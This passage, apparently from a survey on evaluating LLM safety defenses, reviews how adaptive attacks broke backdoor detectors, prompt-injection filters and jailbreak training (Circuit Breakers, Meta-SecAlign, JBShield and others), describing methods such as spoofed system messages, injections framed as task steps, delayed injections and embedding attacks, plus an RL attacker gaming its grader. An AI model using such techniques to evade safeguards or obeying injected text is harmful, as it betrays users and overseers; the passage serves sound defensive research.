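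It is less clear whether the probe is hard to extract. Yi and colleagues took ten requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and used the one that the model refused most consistently as the probe. An attacker who built the model can apply the same rule to all of AdvBench and get a short list of likely probes. A defender could avoid this by writing new probes and choosing among them at random, but the experiments would then need to be repeated with probes chosen that way.

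The threat model can also make the probe hard to keep secret, because the attacker publishes the model and lets users reach it only through an API. An attacker who can read the incoming queries will soon notice the same harmful request attached to many users' messages. The probe is more likely to stay secret if an independent company runs the servers and keeps the queries private. Changing probes often also helps, provided the attacker can't update the model in response.

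The experiment also leaves open how much the attacker needs to know. Yi and colleagues tested a backdoor that spares one known probe, but not whether a backdoor trained to spare many harmful requests would also spare a new one. If it would, keeping the probe secret would give little protection, and if not, their argument would be much stronger. The second attacker in the table does not settle this, because its backdoor needed a certain word as well as the trigger, and any message that activated it brought both to the probe.

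The attacker who delayed the harmful part of the answer didn't need to know the probe. Yi and colleagues restored the AUC to 0.961 by sampling 50 tokens per reply instead of ten. But they chose this length after seeing the attack, and an attacker who expects longer samples could delay the harmful part further. Longer samples are also slower, and in their tests on ordinary triggers, detection gradually got worse as samples grew beyond ten tokens.

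## Attackers who adapt to the defense

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT against six attackers, all of whom knew how it works, and two of them made it useless. Many papers on language model defenses include no such attackers. Jain, Hartmann and Li note in *Adaptive Adversaries* that most safety benchmarks still rely on attacks collected in advance. Image classifier researchers gave up that practice after a series of embarrassing results between 2017 and 2020.

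### Three rounds of broken image defenses

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. With images, the change can be too small to see. By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers resist such images had failed, so researchers turned to detecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker didn't know there was a detector. The second knew the detector's type and how its makers had trained it, and the third also knew its exact parameters.

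None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker with full knowledge. One of them was a classifier with an extra category for altered images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the attacks from the unaware attacker. It caught none from the attacker with full knowledge, whose changes to the images were only about 10% larger on average. For this attack, Carlini and Wagner only had to run the same attack program on the defended classifier instead of the original one.

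*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were meant to resist attackers with full access, but none had a mathematical proof. Attack programs for images usually follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make the classifier's answer worse. Seven of the defenses made the gradient useless, for example by adding a random step or one that has no gradient. Images that could fool the classifier still existed, but the usual programs could no longer find them.

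Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing gradients and broke six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly. The designers of one randomized defense had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%. Both defenses they could not break used training on adversarial examples, and one was the method of Mądry and colleagues described earlier.

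In 2017 almost no defense papers included an attack designed for the defense they proposed, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen recent defenses from major conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and broke them all with well-known techniques. Many of the defenders had reused an attack that beat an older defense without redesigning it for their own.

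Adaptive attacks can be partly automated, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded that they can't be after finding that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a program that assembles an attack for each defense from components of earlier attacks. On 10 of 24 defenses, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than the best standard set of attacks, and on the rest it did about as well or better. But people had invented those earlier attacks and extracted the components from them.

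Athalye and colleagues say that a test should include attacks designed after the defense is finished, by someone who knows how it works and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defenders then change the defense, they need a new attack designed for the new version. By this standard, the longer samples that let BEAT withstand one of its attackers still need to be tested against an attack designed for them. Carlini and colleagues add that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, since people tuned those settings to other defenses.

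After more than a decade of research, the image defenses that withstand adaptive attackers still have serious limits. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training remains effective, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images, scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other threat models. Some defenses have provable guarantees, but these typically cover only changes even smaller than the ones people fail to notice.

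### Eight agent defenses and an attacker with full access

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to prompt injection. It tests eight defenses on two small agents, built on Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, using 100 randomly chosen cases from InjecAgent. In half of the cases, the attacker tries to make the agent take a directly harmful action, such as making a payment. In the other half, the attacker tries to make the agent find private data and send it to them.

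The attacker could change only the outside content that the agent reads, but had full knowledge of the agent's model, the defense and the prompts (white-box access). For each case, a program used the model's gradients to find a string of text that made the injection more effective. Zhan and colleagues modified the program for each defense. Against a detector, for instance, the string also had to make the detector less likely to flag the injection.

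All eight defenses failed more than half the time on every agent they were tested on (two didn't suit the Llama agent). The Protect AI detector flagged 61% of the plain injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

Zhan and colleagues point out that these success rates exceed those of plain injections against undefended agents, which were 56% for Vicuna and 9% for Llama. That comparison is not quite fair to the defenses, because the plain injections had no optimized string. Zhan and colleagues also report a better comparison for two of the defenses, one that paraphrases the outside content and one that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. In this comparison, both attacks use an optimized string, but only one string was optimized with the defense in place.

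| Defense | Agent | ASR, string optimized without the defense | ASR, string optimized against the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Improbable-text filter | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

A researcher who had tested paraphrasing on the Llama agent with the unadapted strings would have reported an ASR of 8%.

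The attack also had an obvious weakness, since the program optimized each string only for the agent's first action and stealing data takes two. On the Vicuna agent, the adapted attacks succeeded 90% of the time on average when one harmful action was enough and 68% when the agent had to steal data. A better attack would presumably succeed more often.

But few real attackers have this much access, and 7- and 8-billion-parameter models are easy to attack. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers with less access or combinations of defenses. They also didn't measure benign utility, so an operator can't use their results to decide which of the eight defenses is worth having.

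### Twelve defenses and four classes of attack

Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers don't need most of this access. Their study came out in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security 2026 conference. They distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the full access that Zhan and colleagues assumed. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and see what the model returns, with one kind seeing its answers and their probabilities or scores, and the other seeing only the answers.

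The researchers picked twelve defenses to cover a wide range of techniques: three that add instructions to the prompt, three that train the model on attacks, four detectors and two hidden checks. They left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because injections would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They tested each defense as its original paper did, sometimes adding another benchmark. They tested eight of the twelve against injections in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo.

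All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores the results, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to propose better ones. The four classes differ in who or what does the proposing:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's gradients to choose which pieces of text to replace. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable for language models and used one against a single defense, RPO.
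- In reinforcement learning attacks, an LLM without safety training writes an attack, sees the result and tries again, for five rounds. It plays 32 such sessions for each case, and training makes its successful strategies more likely. It also received the methods section of the paper that describes the defense.
- Search attacks keep a pool of earlier attempts, which one LLM rewrites and another rates from 1 to 10. The attacker could make up to 800 queries per scenario.
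- Human attackers took part in an online competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

Automated attackers tend to exploit the grader as well as the defense. In the test of a defense called StruQ, the reinforcement learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which does not show whether the defense works. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand. In the competition, human judges ruled on appeals when the automatic grading had gone wrong.

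The table compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones for nine of the defenses. The figures for the four detectors come from agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Kind | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | added instructions | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | added instructions | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | training | 2% | 96% |
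| Protect AI | detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | detector | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | detector | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | detector | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | hidden check | near 0% | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | hidden check | 0% to 23%, depending on the model | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

The three other defenses did no better. The reinforcement learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, both of which defend against jailbreaks. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore injections.

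The 1% in the first two rows is a best case. Results for individual models show how much stronger the fixed attack made some defenses look than they were, and that one model was considerably harder to attack than the others.

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74.2% |
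| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73.2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39.2% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 57.7% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. Anyone who tested a new defense on that model with that attack would have measured an ASR of 0%, whether or not the defense worked.

Nasr and colleagues write that defenses that add instructions offer no improvement over an undefended model, which is true of Gemini but probably not of GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and a drop that large is unlikely to be chance with about 80 scenarios. They believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, and they may be right, but that is a prediction rather than a measured result.

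Contestants in the competition broke all 40 challenges. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. The contestants and the search program both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. The contestants as a group succeeded in all 29, and the program succeeded in 69%. This compares up to several hundred people with a single run of a program whose results vary a good deal from run to run. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

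The contestants broke every defense without knowing which one they faced, or whether there was one. In He and colleagues' terms, they were iterative-adaptive but not defense-adaptive.

### What each defense had assumed

The attacks that worked usually violated some assumption about what an attacker would do.

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, as described in the first section. Both rest on the idea that an injection works by making the model lose track of the user's task. Many successful injections instead presented the attacker's step as something the task required, so keeping the model focused on the task doesn't protect against them.

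The original test of Spotlighting could not have exposed this problem because it used only variations of one simple attack, an instruction to forget the task and reply with a keyword. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports that the defense reduced the ASR from above 50% to below 2% on 1,000 documents containing these attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which studied Google's own version of the defense, reports that the marks work mainly by splitting the attack's words into unusual pieces, which makes the model less likely to act on them. If so, the protection may depend more on how an attack is worded than on whether the model can distinguish untrusted text.

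Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train a model on examples of attacks, on the assumption that future attacks will be similar enough to those examples. The reinforcement learning attacker mostly got past such training by imitating messages from the system, a form of structural spoofing in the earlier taxonomy. Nasr and colleagues see a parallel with image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed. Training image classifiers against attacks held up only when researchers kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, as Mądry and colleagues did, and then only for the kind of attack used in training.

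A detector can work only if injections look different from harmless text, and many successful injections read like routine office notices. Suppose our email assistant reads a message asking it to copy the finance team on every reply about invoices. This may be company policy or an attempt to steal information, and a detector can't tell which from the text alone. A detector strict enough to block all such messages would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

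Data Sentinel is a secret-word check like the one in the first section, and it assumes that any injection will distract the model from repeating the word. The attacker found injections that redefined the task but still let the model repeat the word. *MELON* (2025), whose subtitle includes the phrase "provable defense", runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral task. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction must have come from the document. This works as long as an injection has the same effect in both runs.

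Using Llama-3.3-70B, the search program found, by trial and error, injections that acted only in the first run. These succeeded 76% of the time when the program had no information about MELON, and 95% when it also had the paper and code. An attack can be called "adaptive" because it learns from repeated attempts or because it uses knowledge of the defense. The two figures show the effect of each on the same defense, and repeated attempts alone accounted for most of the success.

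### Why a successful attack proves more than a failed one

Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one working method to show that a defense can fail, while a defender has to show that no method works. A test gives only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR. Trying more attacks can raise this bound but never lower it.

Suppose the makers of our email detector say that no attacker can succeed in more than 5% of cases. If a tester breaks 40 of 80 cases, the best possible attacker's success rate on those cases is at least 50%, and the claim is false even if every other attack fails. If the tester breaks only 2 of the 80, that rate could be anything from 2.5% to 100%.

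A successful attack is also easy to check, since the tester can share it for others to run. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses before publishing. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

However, a successful attack refutes only what the defenders claimed. If the company had claimed in its brochure that the detector blocks 98% of the 500 injections in its test set, that claim would still be true after an adaptive attacker broke the detector. A claim to block "98% of unseen attacks" is vague enough that the company could later say it meant only the attacks in the test set.

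How strongly a failed attack supports a defense depends on who attempted the attack and how hard they tried. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked added randomness to the network, and at first it caught 60% of the images they had designed to evade it. They realized that their program was optimizing a quantity poorly suited to this detector. When they optimized a different quantity, 98% of the attacks succeeded. A researcher who stopped at the first result would have reported that the defense was partly effective.

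The designers of a defense have an incentive to stop attacking it early. Nearly all of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already survived an adaptive attack by their own designers, so surviving such an attack is weak evidence that a defense works. The defense by Mądry and colleagues has a much better record. Athalye and colleagues tried to break it and could only reduce its accuracy to 47%, about the same as the 46% its designers had reported. Years of failed attempts by independent experts are good evidence that it works against small changes to pixels, though nobody has proved that a stronger attack is impossible.

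A checklist can't substitute for such attempts. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defense merely hides its gradients, such as attackers with less access doing better than attackers with more, but they warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat a defense as sound if it showed none of the signs.

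### Objections to these tests

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited computing power because they want to know whether each defense can be broken, not how much effort it takes. They argue that a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors is not secure in the way good encryption is. This is a fair way to judge a claim of robustness. But no real attacker has unlimited computing power, and an operator also cares how much effort an attack takes, since an attacker may give up or choose an easier target.

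The search attacks needed few queries when they succeeded. In those scenarios, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the defense and the model.

I find the assumption about how much the attacker can see more questionable. The search program received each detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, and the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. Somebody who emails a stranger's assistant usually sees none of this. That hardly matters for a public detector such as PIGuard, because an attacker can download it and practice on a private copy. But a company that keeps its detector private and reveals nothing about blocked messages may be better protected than these results suggest, at least until an attacker finds a way to get feedback.

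The results also don't rank the defenses, as Nasr and colleagues say. RPO and StruQ, for example, faced different attacks on different benchmarks. The defenses in the second table of their results above faced the same search program in the same scenarios, so their ASRs are easier to compare. On Gemini, PIGuard had the lowest ASR, at 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74.2% to 39.2%. Part of its apparent robustness may come from blocking so much that the agent often can't do anything. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Protect AI detector reduced ordinary work by exactly the same amount and still let 90% of the attacks through.

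Defenders of detectors can argue, and Nasr and colleagues agree, that most attackers are not experts and that a filter which stops copied attacks is worth having. But the paper's results are a reason to check each product. On Gemini, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time with no defense, 28% with Model Armor, 26% with PromptGuard and 15% with Protect AI. Only PIGuard stopped it completely, with the drawback just described.

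The competition gives some idea of how defenses fare against people of mixed ability. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. These figures come from a single scenario, and not every model had a lower attack success rate with MELON. Still, a defense that a determined group will always break can make attacks much harder for a casual attacker.

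Finally, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defense. Real attackers make the same choice, and worst-case ASR assumes that they do, but choosing attacks this way would be a serious flaw in a comparison of attacks.

The choice of defenses matters more for how far the results generalize. Nasr and colleagues, like Tramèr and colleagues before them, chose defenses for variety, so the failure of all twelve does not mean that every published defense would fail. Athalye and colleagues excluded two defenses with proofs, and Nasr and colleagues similarly excluded systems that plan before reading untrusted text. The long record of broken defenses therefore consists almost entirely of defenses whose only support was that earlier attacks had failed.

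## Four defenses followed through later tests

When a defense passes its first test and fails a later one, the later attacker may have used a new technique, had more access, tried harder or used more conversation turns. Four well-known defenses now have enough published tests to show which of these happened. The first two, R2D2 and Circuit Breakers, date from 2024 and mainly protected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their numbers are outdated, but the way their claims failed is still instructive.

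### R2D2

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, compared 18 attack methods on 33 models, using a shared collection of 510 harmful behaviors. They also trained a defended model, R2D2, in the way that had worked for Mądry and colleagues on images, by generating new attacks throughout training. Their attack program was GCG, which needed 20 minutes to write a single attack. To save time, they kept a pool of attacks and improved it gradually:

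1. Start with a pool of 180 attacks.
2. At each training step, pick eight of them and let GCG improve them slightly against the current model.
3. Train the model to make the reply the attacker wants less likely and a refusal more likely, and include ordinary conversations so that it stays useful.
4. Every 50 steps, reset a fifth of the pool.

The abstract says the method "greatly enhances LLM robustness across a wide range of attacks". GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2 and about 31% of the time against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. Every other attack in the comparison also did worse with the training than without it.

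Training used only GCG, so the other attacks tested the defense against unseen techniques, and several still worked well. PAIR and TAP, in which one LLM keeps rewriting a request until another complies, succeeded 48% and 61% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that training on several diverse attacks "may be necessary to obtain generalizable robustness".

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) published the next test two months later, in the first version of *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. Their standard attack combined a fixed prompt with a suffix improved by random search. It succeeded on all 50 test requests against Llama 2 but on only 12% against R2D2. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one prompt structure, a request followed by a suffix, so they switched to in-context prompts, which give the model an example to imitate.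 These prompts succeeded on 90% of requests without random search and on 100% with it.

The requests and the grader were the same in both tests, so the change of technique explains the jump from 12% to 100%. In-context prompts were less effective on Llama 2, so the jump reflects a specific weakness in R2D2 that GCG could not reveal, not just a stronger attack.

Three of the HarmBench authors soon tried another approach. In their next paper, R2D2 appears as a baseline that "shows limited generalizability".

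### Circuit Breakers

That paper was *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024). Andriushchenko, who had just helped to break R2D2, was a coauthor. Instead of training on attacks, they trained on harmful responses and changed the model's activations while it processes them. The loss for a harmful text is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\; \cos(h_{\text{orig}}, h_{\text{new}})\big)$$

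where $h_{\text{orig}}$ stands for the original model's activations and $h_{\text{new}}$ for those of the model in training. At the start the two models are identical, so the cosine is 1. Training pushes it toward 0, where the new activations are at right angles to the ones that used to produce the harmful text. A second loss keeps activations on harmless texts as they were.

Zou and colleagues argue that a harmful answer has the same internal representation whichever attack elicits it. They therefore call the method "attack-agnostic" and say that it works "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". Their training data contained no attack prompts, although they used fixed attacks from HarmBench's validation set to choose the training settings. But when they trained on one category of harm and tested on others, protection depended largely on how similar the categories were.

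The average attack success rate (ASR) over nine attacks and plain requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss of ordinary ability, and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. Most surprisingly, an embedding attack succeeded only 9.6% of the time on Llama and 15.7% on Mistral.

### Why an embedding attack and a text attack test different claims

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. An embedding attacker sets these numbers directly and can use values that no token has, whereas someone typing text is limited to the embeddings of existing tokens. The attacker must run the model themselves, so the threat mainly concerns models whose weights are public. Zou and colleagues call the attack unrealistically strong and use it as a stand-in for the worst case.

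Let $T$ be the inputs that someone can type and $E$ all possible embedding inputs of the same length. Every text has an embedding, so $T$ is part of $E$. If $s(x)$ is 1 when input $x$ produces the harmful answer and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\max_{x \in T} s(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in E} s(x)$$

If the best possible embedding attack fails on a request, no text of that length can succeed. A low ASR for embedding attacks would therefore be excellent evidence of robustness to text, provided the attack used was close to the best possible. A high ASR shows much less about text, because the inputs that worked may not correspond to anything a person could type.

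Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, showed that the original attack's ASR was far below the maximum. They changed the optimization rule, changed the starting point, and checked 20 responses per request during the search. The first two changes raised the ASR from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral. Adding the third raised it to 100% on both models. Zou and colleagues had released their code and models, and Schwinn and Geisler thank them for helping with the evaluation.

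Allowing twenty attempts per request suits this threat model, because people who run a model on their own machines can try as many times as they like. However, it would raise the success rate against almost any defense. The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers.

The paper's boldest claim was that circuit breakers remove a model's ability to produce harmful output. The new result contradicts this, since the right embeddings still produced such output every time. It does not refute the claim about unseen text attacks, but the best evidence for that claim no longer held.

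### People with thirty minutes each

Li, Han and colleagues did test the claim about text in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They hired experienced red-teamers, people who look for weaknesses by attacking a system, and gave them an ordinary chat window. For each of 240 HarmBench behaviors, up to three people independently tried to elicit it, each for at most 30 minutes and with no limit on messages. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o checked the apparent successes.

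The table compares their results with six automated attacks. LAT and DERTA are two other training methods. All three defended models are based on Llama-3-8B.

| Defense | Best automated attack | Six automated attacks combined | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

A successful attack on Circuit Breakers took people 13.9 minutes on average. They had less access to the model than some of the programs, two of which used its weights and gradients. Li and colleagues also tested Cygnet, a closed model that combines circuit breakers with related methods. No text attack worked on Cygnet in the paper by Zou and colleagues, but people succeeded 70.4% of the time in Li and colleagues' test. People broke Cygnet more easily than plain Circuit Breakers, although it had looked safer in automated tests.

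Li and colleagues released 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, or about five each. The study can't show whether the extra turns or the human ingenuity mattered more, because both changed at once. It also doesn't show how much protection the defenses gave, because the red-teamers attacked only defended models.

Zou and colleagues could object that they limited their claim to single-turn conversations in the last section of their paper, but they set no such limit in the abstract, where they promise robustness to "unseen attacks". Nasr and colleagues later defeated Circuit Breakers too, with a reinforcement learning attacker.

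### StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign are three versions of one defense against prompt injection, and Sizhe Chen and David Wagner worked on all three. *StruQ* (2024) introduced a separate channel for untrusted data and trained the model to follow only the instructions outside it. In its summary, *StruQ* claims security against many kinds of "human-crafted prompt injections", including adaptive ones, but only an improvement against attacks found by optimization.

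*SecAlign* (2024) kept the separate channel and changed the training. Each example contains an input $x$ with an injection, a good answer $y_w$ that does what the user asked, and a bad answer $y_l$ that obeys the injection. Training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y)}$$

$p_{\text{new}}(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to input $x$ under the model being trained, and $p_{\text{orig}}(y)$ is its probability under the original model, so $g$ measures how much more likely the answer has become. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls when the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one, so the model learns which answers to avoid as well as which to give.

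The SecAlign paper reported good robustness and a negligible loss of utility. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested the same method on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and on agent tasks. The share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. No injection succeeded, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the agent did so little that an attacker had little to hijack.

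The cause was a shortcut similar to those in the section on same-source test sets. SecAlign's training examples always had the injection at the end, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's own request. Chen and colleagues moved about half the injections to the beginning of the data. They also replaced the training answers, which came from an outdated model, with the undefended model's own answers. With either change alone, the agent completed 15.5% of its tasks, and with both it completed 84.5%.

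That is higher than the undefended model's figure, but the gain appeared only on this Llama model. On three other models, the defense lowered the figure by one to two points.

Chen and colleagues write that "this security generalizes to diverse downstream tasks unseen during Meta-SecAlign training". They trained on general instructions with simple injections, so the agent tasks in AgentDojo were a new domain. The attack success rate there fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. They also ran GCG on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. It succeeded 98.1% of the time on the undefended 70B model and 53.8% with SecAlign. Meta-SecAlign lowered this to 47.1%, so almost half of the attacks still worked.

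Several papers tested Meta-SecAlign in 2026. *PISmith* (2026) presents the attack generator whose output He and colleagues used to train weak defenders, and reports training it against Meta-SecAlign-8B. *SecOPD* (2026), which presents a successor to Meta-SecAlign, used the same generator on a 27B model. The table lists their results alongside others.

| Attack | Defended model | ASR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
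| Fixed injections on AgentDojo | Llama, 70B | 1.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| Gradient-based (GCG) | Llama, 70B | 47.1% | Chen and colleagues |
| Injection that acts at a later turn | Llama, 70B | 11.8% | *Defusing Explosive Prompts* |
| Average of six black-box adaptive attacks | Llama, 8B | 5.0% | He and colleagues |
| Best search attack, one attempt | Llama, 8B | 21% | *PISmith* |
| Trained attacker, one attempt | Llama, 8B | 87% | *PISmith* |
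| Trained attacker, ten attempts | Llama, 8B | 100% | *PISmith* |
| Trained attacker | Qwen, 27B | 94.0% | *SecOPD* |

The 5.0% is less impressive than it looks, because the same six attacks averaged only about 14% on the undefended model. The figure for delayed injections shows a gap in the training. Meta-SecAlign-70B resisted every injection when it arrived, but by the time a delayed injection took effect, it was part of the conversation history and the newest message was a harmless one from the user. At that later turn, the defense lowered the ASR only from 17.1% to 11.8%. With full access to the weights, the strongest optimizers in *Claudini* (2026) succeeded every time on the 70B model.

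Small differences between these tests shouldn't count for much. On InjecAgent, Chen and colleagues found 0.5% for Meta-SecAlign-70B and 53.8% for the undefended model, while *Heads of Security* (2026) measured 5% and 16%. The two tests arranged the prompts and scored the results differently.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the latest version of their paper that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". Chen and Wagner have since worked on two repairs. *SecPO* (2026) generates new injections against the current model during training, as R2D2 did with jailbreaks, but uses one LLM to propose them and another to judge them. SecOPD trains the model with more detailed feedback on its own outputs, and cut the trained attacker's success on the 27B model from 94.0% to 9.0%. On AgentDojo, the same two defenses scored 5.5% and 4.7%, so a reader who saw only those results would have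 thought them about equally good.

### JBShield and its replacement

In the abstract of *JBShield* (2025), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues fault earlier defenses for failing to "withstand the test of time". JBShield measures two signals in a model's activations. One is strong when a prompt is harmful, and the other when a prompt contains features typical of jailbreaks. The detector flags a prompt only if both signals exceed their thresholds. A second component then adjusts the activations to make a safe answer more likely.

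Zhang and colleagues report that JBShield detected jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 0.95 over nine attacks and five models, and reduced ASR from 61% to 2%. They calibrated the detector for each attack with 30 prompts from that same attack, so the detection result does not test it on unseen techniques. In a separate experiment on one model, they calibrated it on one attack and tested it on another. Accuracy mostly stayed above 0.84, and they concluded that JBShield has "notable robustness even when facing unknown and different types of jailbreak attacks". The Puzzler attack was an exception, with an F1 score below 0.2.

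They also tried three adaptive attacks that aimed to weaken the harm signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal. None ever succeeded on Llama-3-8B, and the highest attack success rate on any model was 18%.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, repeated the test on Llama-3-8B with their own attacks. They could not reproduce the original adaptive attacks, because the JBShield paper doesn't describe them in detail and the attack code isn't public. Like the originals, the new attacks were gradient-based and assumed full access. An attack that only suppressed the model's tendency to refuse had an ASR of 6.1%, because JBShield caught nearly all of its prompts. Adding a term that weakened the harm signal raised the ASR to 53.4%. The jailbreak signal stayed strong throughout, but the detector needs both signals to flag a prompt. The ASR was 30.7% against the component that adjusts the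 activations.

The 53.4% covers only the 88 of 100 prompts for which the program produced an attack. Counting the other 12 as failures gives 47%. An attack aimed only at the detector's harm signal succeeded on 50% of 94 prompts, which is also 47 out of 100. So Derya and Sunar clearly broke JBShield, but by this count their final attack was no better than the simpler one.

They then built a replacement, called RTV. It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the model's "refusal direction", along which harmful and harmless prompts differ. It does so at three layers and for the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. From 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, RTV learns what these numbers normally look like. Its score for a new prompt is

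$$M(x) = \min\big(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\; d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\big)$$

where each $d$ is the distance to the center of one group, adjusted for how widely that group varies. A high score means that the prompt resembles neither group, and RTV flags it. Plainly harmful requests pass, on the assumption that the model will refuse them.

RTV needs no jailbreak examples for calibration, so every jailbreak in its test was new in that sense. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught all 164 attacks that had beaten JBShield. But Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying how those attacks behave at different layers, so the nine older attacks are a better test of generalization. RTV caught all the prompts from five of them, but only 72% of those from AutoDAN and 58% from PAIR.

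Two adaptive attackers with full knowledge of RTV succeeded on 4% and 7% of requests and needed about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. Derya and Sunar attribute this to the attacker's conflicting goals, since a prompt must weaken the refusal signal and still look harmless at all three layers.

This test has a problem. The attacker's objective contains a term meant to pull a prompt toward the harmless group, but as printed in the paper, the term gets smaller as the distance from that group grows. Because the program minimizes the objective, the term would push prompts away from the group and make them easier to detect. This may be a misprint. But Derya and Sunar tried five weights for the term, and the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the term was hindering the attack. A correct term that conflicted with the jailbreak could produce the same pattern, so only the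 code, which they promise to release after review, can settle the question.

Even if the formula is a misprint, 7% may not be the worst case among the attacks tested. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, PAIR succeeded on 30% of requests against undefended Llama-3-8B. If RTV misses working PAIR prompts as often as it misses other PAIR prompts, about 13% of requests would get through, even when the attacker knows nothing about RTV. All these results come from a single model.

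### Comparing the causes

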